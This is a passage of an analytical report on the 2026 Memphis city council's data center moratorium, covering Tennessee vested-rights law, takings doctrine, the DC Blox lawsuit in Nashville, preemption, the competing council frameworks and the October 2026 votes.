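The legislature changed this in 2025, effective July 1. For both plans and permits, protection now begins when the developer submits an application that "substantially" complies with local requirements, according to MTAS's *Substantial Compliance Definition* (2025). Local governments must define substantial compliance, and MTAS's sample definition requires an application to include all the necessary documents, plans and forms. A preliminary plan now protects a project for three years, during which the developer must get final approval, secure permits and start preparing the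 site.

Because the legislature rejected the pending ordinance doctrine in 2025, the Memphis council's first vote, on August 18, gave the city no power over applications filed before the third and final reading. Any company that filed a complete application before then could claim the old rules. The council meant to finish in about a month but did not adopt a pause until October 20, which gave developers nine weeks to file.

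It also put part of the ordinance in conflict with state law. The ordinance would have told staff to stop processing applications that companies had already filed properly, but state law would probably require staff to continue. The table is an assessment of how the law would apply to a data center in Memphis on the day a pause began.

| Stage of the project | Rules that probably apply | Risk to the city of refusing to proceed |
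|---|---|---|
| No application | The pause, then the new code | Low |
| Application with required documents missing | The pause | Moderate |
| Complete application, no permit yet | The old code | High |
| Permit issued | The old code | Very high |

The third row is not fully settled. According to MTAS's *Vesting Rights and Periods*, the protection for a building permit begins on submission, but the standards that apply are those in effect "on the date of approval". A bill from the Tennessee General Assembly (2025) had a similar mismatch, using the date of submission for preliminary plans but the date of approval for building permits. A city attorney could use that wording to argue that a pause adopted between submission and approval still applies. However, the legislature also declared that cities should judge applications by the law at the time of filing. That declaration supports the opposite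 reading and is probably the better guide to what the legislature wanted.

A city can override a vested right in a few situations, such as when the owner consents in writing. According to MTAS's *Development Standards Enforcement*, it can also do so if it finds, in writing, that a particular project seriously threatens public health, safety or welfare and that the developer can't reduce the threat within a reasonable time. Memphis would need evidence about a specific site, not just a general worry about data centers, but its best evidence of harm concerned a power plant in Mississippi.

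Minihard, the fourth data center, was about as safe from a pause as a project can be, because SpaceXAI had applied after the 2025 change and was already building. The city might have argued that the application was incomplete because it left out the building's purpose, but that argument would have been hard to make after staff had accepted the application and let construction begin.

### When a delay becomes a taking

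The Fifth Amendment requires a government to pay when it takes private property for public use. A rule that restricts what owners may do with their land can also count as a taking, even if the government never occupies the land. A developer barred from building for a year could therefore claim that Memphis owed it money.

The leading case is *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2002. In the early 1980s, the agency stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it wrote a regional plan. Landowners relied on an earlier ruling that a rule removing all economic use of a property is automatically a taking. They argued that the agency had taken all use of their land during those months and owed them compensation for that period.

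The court disagreed, 6 to 3. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that a court has to consider a property over its whole life, and that land regains its value when a temporary ban ends. A moratorium is therefore not automatically a taking. Courts have to weigh how much the owner lost, whether the government upset reasonable expectations the owner had relied on when investing, and what kind of action the government took.

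*Tahoe-Sierra*, which cities often cite as permission for moratoria, held only that a temporary moratorium is not automatically a taking that requires compensation under the federal Constitution. The landowners had argued only for an automatic rule, so the Court did not decide whether they would have won under the balancing test. Justice Stevens also wrote that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism". A pause that satisfies *Tahoe-Sierra* can still violate Tennessee's vested rights law.

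By these standards, a takings claim against the original Memphis ordinance looked weak. The pause would last exactly a year, it had a clear purpose, and the owner of an industrial lot could still build a warehouse or a factory on it, whereas the owners at Lake Tahoe could build almost nothing. Courts would have been more skeptical of the 18-month version that failed in October, and would be much less skeptical of the 135-day pause that the council adopted. A series of extensions would be riskier than any of these, so Wade's warning about an indefinite moratorium was sound.

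Four days before the council's first vote, a three-judge federal appeals panel made such claims easier to bring, though not easier to win. *SW Nashville EB Owner, LLC v. Metro. Gov't of Nashville* (Hermandorfer, 2026) concerned a derelict building in Nashville's East Bank district. Its owner applied in June 2022 to build housing that the zoning allowed by right. Nashville's planning commission put an indefinite hold on the property because the city might need part of it for a road. More than four years later, the hold was still in place, and the owner said it was paying about $200,000 a month to keep the land.

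The trial judge had dismissed the case as premature because Nashville had never formally approved or rejected the application. The Sixth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Tennessee, reversed the dismissal. Judge Hermandorfer reasoned that freezing all development was itself a decision about the property, so the owner could sue without waiting for another decision. A developer in Memphis could make the same argument as soon as a moratorium passed.

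An owner who sued over the pause might still lose. The judges did not decide whether Nashville had taken any property, and they cited an earlier ruling that a delay must be "extraordinary" to amount to a taking. The East Bank hold was also much harsher than the Memphis proposal, since it had no end date, blocked every kind of building and came from outside the normal permit process. At $200,000 a month, a one-year pause would cost an owner about $2.4 million, which is small next to the $700 million that DC Blox planned to spend by the Nashville Zoo.

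A council may care more about the cost of a lawsuit than about its odds of losing. A developer sued Hill County, Texas, in federal court for $100 million over its data center moratorium, according to *Machines Fight Back* (2026), an alert from the law firm K&L Gates. The county soon repealed the moratorium and adopted new approval procedures instead, the firm reported in *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026). No court had ruled against the county. Texas counties have much less power over land use than Tennessee cities do, so Hill County had more reason to give in than Memphis would.

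A suit in North Carolina is closer to what Memphis might have faced. ECO TIP West, a land development company, sued Chatham County over a 12-month pause that blocked a 750-megawatt project on land zoned for heavy industry. The company claimed it had vested rights and had invested $11 million before the pause, according to the North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026). In Memphis, 5C Group could have made a similar claim about later phases of its project at the old Fred's headquarters.

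### DC Blox's lawsuit against Nashville

The dispute over a data center near the Nashville Zoo was the first real test of a data center pause under Tennessee law. DC Blox sued in federal court on August 11, a week before the Memphis council's first vote. The company asked a judge to nullify Nashville's moratorium and order the city to resume work on the company's demolition, grading and building permits, according to Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026).

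One of DC Blox's two main arguments was that its rights had vested, because Nashville's zoning administrator had accepted a data center as a lawful use of the site when the company applied. It added that the property had housed a data center before. City officials disputed that the rights had vested. The company's other main argument was that Nashville had violated its right to equal protection by passing "a targeted attack against DC Blox". As evidence, it alleged that the city had kept reviewing another data center's pending application while putting DC Blox's on hold.

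On October 7, the judge largely dismissed the case (Akers, *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*). The judge also refused to suspend the moratorium in the meantime. One reason for the dismissal was that the company had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it claimed (Law360, *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*). The dismissal was without prejudice, so the company could try again, and it had 21 days to file a clearer version of some claims (Byrom, 2026, *DC Blox Lawsuit Thrown Out By Judge, Preliminary Injunction Denied*).

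The ruling was good news for Memphis, but not as good as the headlines suggested. The company lost because it described its rights unclearly, so a clearer complaint might still succeed. The ruling came after the Memphis council had postponed its final vote and two weeks before the council adopted the 135-day pause, so members knew that a federal judge had declined to block a similar measure.

The vesting argument then gained support from Nashville's zoning administrator, Joel Hargis. In a November 10 letter, he told the Board of Zoning Appeals that the city could not apply its new data center rules to the project. Hargis had first classified the project as an office, then as a warehouse after receiving floor plans on July 17, four days before the council passed the rules. Focal News' *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026) quoted the letter's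 description of the building as "overwhelmingly warehouse storage for computers".

Council member Courtney Johnston objected that this would let a developer secure rights with an incomplete application. "They could draw a snowman on a piece of paper," Johnston said, and call it a site plan. Her objection has some force because the legislature did require substantial compliance, but construction floor plans amount to much more than the drawing she described.

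The board sided with Johnston and the zoo on December 3, Montesinos reported. That settled the question for the moment, though a court might disagree. The decision is hard to reconcile with the 2025 change unless the application lacked something important. The federal case was also still pending, with a hearing scheduled for December 1. That hearing was probably about a revised complaint or a request to reconsider. Focal News called it an appeal, but a trial judge wouldn't hear an appeal from a dismissal. The hearing's outcome is unclear.

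The equal protection claim would have been harder to bring against Memphis. The sponsors acted because of one company, but their ordinance covered every new data center and probably would have let that company finish its building. The claim would have been stronger if staff had later used the vague definition to let one owner expand and refuse another.

### Whether the state or Washington could overrule the city

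The legislature could override even a perfectly drafted pause, because a city has only the powers its state gives it, and the state can take them back. This is called preemption. The vested rights law is already a mild form of it, since it stops cities from applying new rules to certain projects.

In August, State Sen. Heidi Campbell, a Nashville Democrat, announced plans for a bill that would guarantee local governments the authority to approve or reject data centers. The Memphis Flyer reported that the announcement came amid concerns that the legislature might restrict local rules instead. Those concerns were reasonable, because legislators had strengthened developers' rights a year earlier and had overridden a Memphis ordinance limiting traffic stops in 2024, and Campbell is in the minority party. But not every prominent Republican wanted to help data center developers. WPLN (2026) reported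 that Sen. Marsha Blackburn, then running for governor, had joined the opposition to the project near the Nashville Zoo.

The legislature's regular session begins in January, so neither kind of bill could pass before 2027 without a special session. If the 135 days ran from the October 20 vote, the Memphis pause would end on March 4, when the legislature would normally still be in session. Legislators could then confirm or remove the council's authority while the city was finishing its rules.

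Federal preemption seemed less likely. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump called for a federal law overriding some state AI laws, but told officials not to propose overriding state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The Justice Department did cite national security in trying to end the NAACP's lawsuit over the Southaven turbines, but it was defending equipment already running, and a pause on new buildings would not have affected Grok's existing computers.

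## September 2026: rival rules and a postponed final vote

The moratorium passed its second reading on September 1, two weeks after all 13 council members had voted for it on the first. The Memphis Flyer reported the result but not the count, so it isn't clear whether anyone had changed sides. Some members had begun to push back, though. Philip Spinosa and Jeff Warren each proposed rules for data centers that day, and other members tried to delay both proposals through procedure, according to Hardiman. Supporters of the pause had the clearest reason to want that delay, since colleagues could more easily vote against a moratorium if they could vote for new rules instead.

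Neither set of rules could have affected Minihard much, because it already had its building permit. But a similar building proposed later would have had to comply with them.

### Spinosa's framework

Spinosa presented his framework to the council's Planning and Zoning committee. He compared the data center boom to the space race and argued that Memphis could stay open to development without accepting a company's terms. He wanted the city, the county, MLGW, TVA and residents to work out the details together. The framework had five parts. The Flyer's summary lists six topics, but the last two, local economic participation and permanent jobs, probably made up one part.

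The part on the environment called for compliance with environmental standards, which companies must already follow. The argument over turbines has mostly been about what those standards require. A city rule that only repeated the duty to comply would not have changed the county health department's view that it had no authority over temporary turbines. To get a different result, Memphis would have to set its own limit, as Nashville did when it restricted fossil fuel generation to emergencies. Even that might not affect a building like Minihard, whose turbines would probably be in Mississippi.

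Spinosa also wanted to protect ratepayers from the cost of new infrastructure, which Tennessee had already largely done. A state law requires any data center with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts in its first three years to pay for its own electricity infrastructure, according to WKRN's *New Tennessee law requires data centers to pay for their own electricity*. Minihard would need at least ten times that threshold for computing alone. Brent Taylor, a Republican senator from Memphis, was one of the law's sponsors.

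xAI had made broader promises in the White House pledge it signed in March. Signers agreed to build, bring or buy all the new generation they need and to pay for delivery upgrades, according to Nixon Peabody's *data center siting strategies* (2026). They also agreed to negotiate "take-or-pay" rates, under which a customer pays for the power it reserves whether or not it uses it. The most useful thing a Memphis rule could have added was a way to enforce these promises. A city rule could also have covered data centers below the state's 50-megawatt threshold.

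Spinosa listed "aquifer and water security" as a goal, but the Flyer's account mentions no limit on how much water a data center could use.

The part on community and resident protection could have been the most important, because it might have set the noise limits and minimum distances from homes that Smiley said the city lacked. It was also the vaguest part. A half-mile buffer like Nashville's might have ruled out another building on Tulane Road, while requiring trees and fencing would have changed very little.

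Spinosa's economic goals would have been hard to apply to a project like Minihard. Local contractors could compete for the construction work, but most of the money would pay for chips and other equipment that Memphis companies don't make. Judging by the estimate for Southaven, the project would create few permanent jobs.

### Warren's ban on thirsty cooling

Warren's narrower plan would have banned data centers whose cooling evaporates large amounts of water or draws heavily on local sources. It also called for public disclosure, penalties and enforcement for future expansions. Warren thought residents mainly objected to data centers arriving when the city "can't say how they're using our resources". He didn't want Memphis to become "a data center desert".

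Evaporative cooling uses relatively little electricity. Closed-loop systems with chillers and fans save water but usually use more electricity. Warren's ban would therefore have pushed developers toward using more electricity, some of which might come from gas turbines.

The ban would probably have had little effect on a building like Minihard, because the company could use air-cooled chillers there, as it does next door at Colossus 2. It would have had more effect on a new data center cooled like Colossus 1, which is expected to use a million gallons a day. Most people would call that a large amount, although the Flyer's account of Warren's plan gives no threshold.

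Warren's wording might also have blocked cooling with recycled water, which the city wanted. Much of the water from the unfinished recycling plant would still evaporate, but it wouldn't come from the aquifer. A ban on evaporation would therefore stop a new data center from using recycled water for cooling, while a ban on withdrawals would allow it. Warren would have needed to exempt recycled water or limit only the use of drinking water and groundwater.

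Of the rules in Warren's plan, disclosure would have mattered most in a case like Minihard. If Memphis had required the company to disclose the building's expected water and power use in its March application, officials would have known almost immediately that it was a data center. The plan also applied to expansions, so the company couldn't have avoided the rule by calling a new building part of Colossus 2.

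### What residents' groups had asked for

Protect Our Aquifer asked for minimum standards in August. On September 1, its director, Sarah Houston, asked the council to focus on water and turbines and to ban city officials from signing nondisclosure agreements. The table compares these requests with the two frameworks. Its last column is an assessment of what they would have meant for a building like Minihard.

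| Subject | Spinosa | Warren | Protect Our Aquifer | Effect on a building like Minihard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Aquifer and water security | Ban on cooling that evaporates or withdraws large amounts | Minimum standards for water sources | Small, if it used air-cooled chillers |
| Turbines | Compliance with environmental standards | None reported | Specific rules | Small, if the turbines were in Mississippi |
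| Public notice | None reported | Public disclosure | Minimum standards | Large: the city would have known its purpose in March |
| Nondisclosure agreements | None reported | None reported | Ban for city officials | Probably none |
| Electricity costs | Protection for ratepayers | None reported | Not among its main requests | Small, because state law already covers much of this |
| Community benefits | Local participation and permanent jobs | None reported | Minimum standards | Depends on whether the council could refuse the project |

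The two frameworks came closest to the group's requests on water and were furthest from them on secrecy. Secrecy had been a problem in Memphis since MLGW officials signed nondisclosure agreements about Colossus 1. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with an existing, approved or proposed data center had such agreements, according to the AI Now Institute, which wants states to prohibit local governments from signing them. Legislators in New York, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois have introduced bills to ban them in economic development deals.

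A Memphis ban would need to cover the utility as well as City Hall. It still wouldn't bind the Greater Memphis Chamber, which is private. It probably wouldn't have exposed Minihard sooner, because the permit application was public and the missing information was the building's purpose.

The Flyer's account of the frameworks also does not mention a hearing or council vote on individual projects. Without either, the council would have had little to bargain with when it asked for jobs or other benefits.

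### Whether quick rules could replace a pause

The council's attorney, Allan Wade, thought a member could vote for both a moratorium and a framework without contradiction. A framework like Spinosa's, he said, would "move the ball down the road faster than a year", so the pause could end early.

Amber Sherman, a community organizer, thought the framework was a way to avoid a pause. During public comment, Sherman called the committee meeting a "mess" and said residents had asked for a clear moratorium but received a framework "that we didn't ask for". Sherman accused the council of trying to appease businesses and donors, and asked why members, "especially the white ones", so often disregarded what the community wanted.

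It is unclear whether Spinosa meant to avoid a pause, but his framework couldn't have replaced one in September. He called it "a first step" that would establish principles. Someone would still have had to turn those principles into specific rules on distance, noise and water use, and then amend the code, which takes months. Nashville's council, by contrast, had detailed rules ready when it passed its pause.

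Houston saw the lack of detail as a reason for the pause. She thanked the council for advancing the moratorium and said it would give the city time to "get these guardrails right". If the council used a framework to agree on its goals at the start of a pause, it would probably finish the rules sooner.

But the frameworks may have reduced support for the moratorium. In August, it was the only proposal that a council member who wanted to regulate data centers could vote for. After September 1, the same member could oppose the pause and still point to a plan for regulation. By late October, the long pause had lost more than half of its original 13 votes, though doubts about the council's legal authority probably contributed too.

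Yolanda Cooper-Sutton objected instead that the drafts ignored the placement of data centers in Black communities. She had been working on a framework with Shelby County Commissioner Erika Sugarmon, but said the council had told her she couldn't move forward with it.

Cooper-Sutton was right that this was a serious omission. Rules on cooling or electricity costs can make a data center easier to live near, but they don't change where it is built. In Memphis that depends mostly on where the industrial districts are, and one of them is beside Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood. The rules could address this by requiring a minimum distance from homes or a council vote on each site. A minimum distance would be more predictable for developers, but it might put a lot of industrial land off limits to data centers. A council vote would be more flexible, but residents would have to rely on members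 to refuse projects in places that had accepted them for decades.

### The postponement to October

The council could have taken its final vote on September 15, but members postponed votes on several data center ordinances until October 6, the Daily Memphian reported, as doubts grew about the council's legal authority.

A delay of one regular meeting was reasonable if members wanted legal advice or time to compare the proposals. But it also gave developers three more weeks to file applications under the old code, a problem that delaying most ordinances wouldn't cause. If the council wanted both the pause and the frameworks, it could have passed the pause on September 15 and kept working on the rules.

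### The October votes

On October 6, in front of more than 100 people, the council postponed the final vote for another two weeks. The crowd began chanting, Cooper-Sutton argued with protesters and accused Smiley of confusing people, and two women fought in the lobby, according to TMZ's *Elon Musk Data Center Fight Sparks Chaos at Memphis City Council Meeting* (2026). Police cleared the chamber. The Daily Memphian's *Memphis City Council to meet to resume session that ended in protest* reported that the council had to call a second meeting that week to finish its agenda.

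The longer pause failed 6-6 on October 20, and the council then passed a 135-day halt on approvals 7-5, West Kentucky Star reported. Each count includes only 12 of the council's 13 members, so one absence or abstention may have decided the first vote.

News organizations disagree about how long the defeated pause would have lasted. On the morning of the vote, CNN's *After a city council meeting on data centers devolved into chaos* (Gainor, 2026) gave its length as "up to a year". That night, CNN's *Memphis leaders reject contentious 18-month pause on new data center development* (Gainor and Reiss, 2026) gave it as 18 months. West Kentucky Star also used 18 months, but CBS News' *Memphis fails to pass 1-year data center moratorium* (2026) and Building Design+Construction's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026) used one year.

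The reported one-year and 18-month moratoriums were almost certainly the same measure. The Daily Memphian's *How the City Council voted on data centers* counted two moratorium proposals that day, and one of them must have been the 135-day halt. Most likely, the sponsors' one-year ordinance was extended to 18 months shortly before the vote or during the meeting, and some reporters kept the original figure. CNN changed its figure within a day, which fits this explanation.

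### Rules proposed since the vote

The next proposals came from Shelby County, whose commissioners were preparing in late November to vote on a framework for data center land-use rules. They also had a separate ordinance that could ban permits for new data centers for up to a year, according to the Daily Memphian's *County Commission follows familiar path on regulating data centers*. A county pause would close the gap that had led Houston to ask for a joint ordinance. But a full year would last well beyond the city's 135 days, so Memphis could end up approving data centers while the county still refused them.

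The city's next step is Mayor Young's 90-day study, which should be finished in early January. If the city's pause ends on March 4, the council will have about two months to turn the findings into law.
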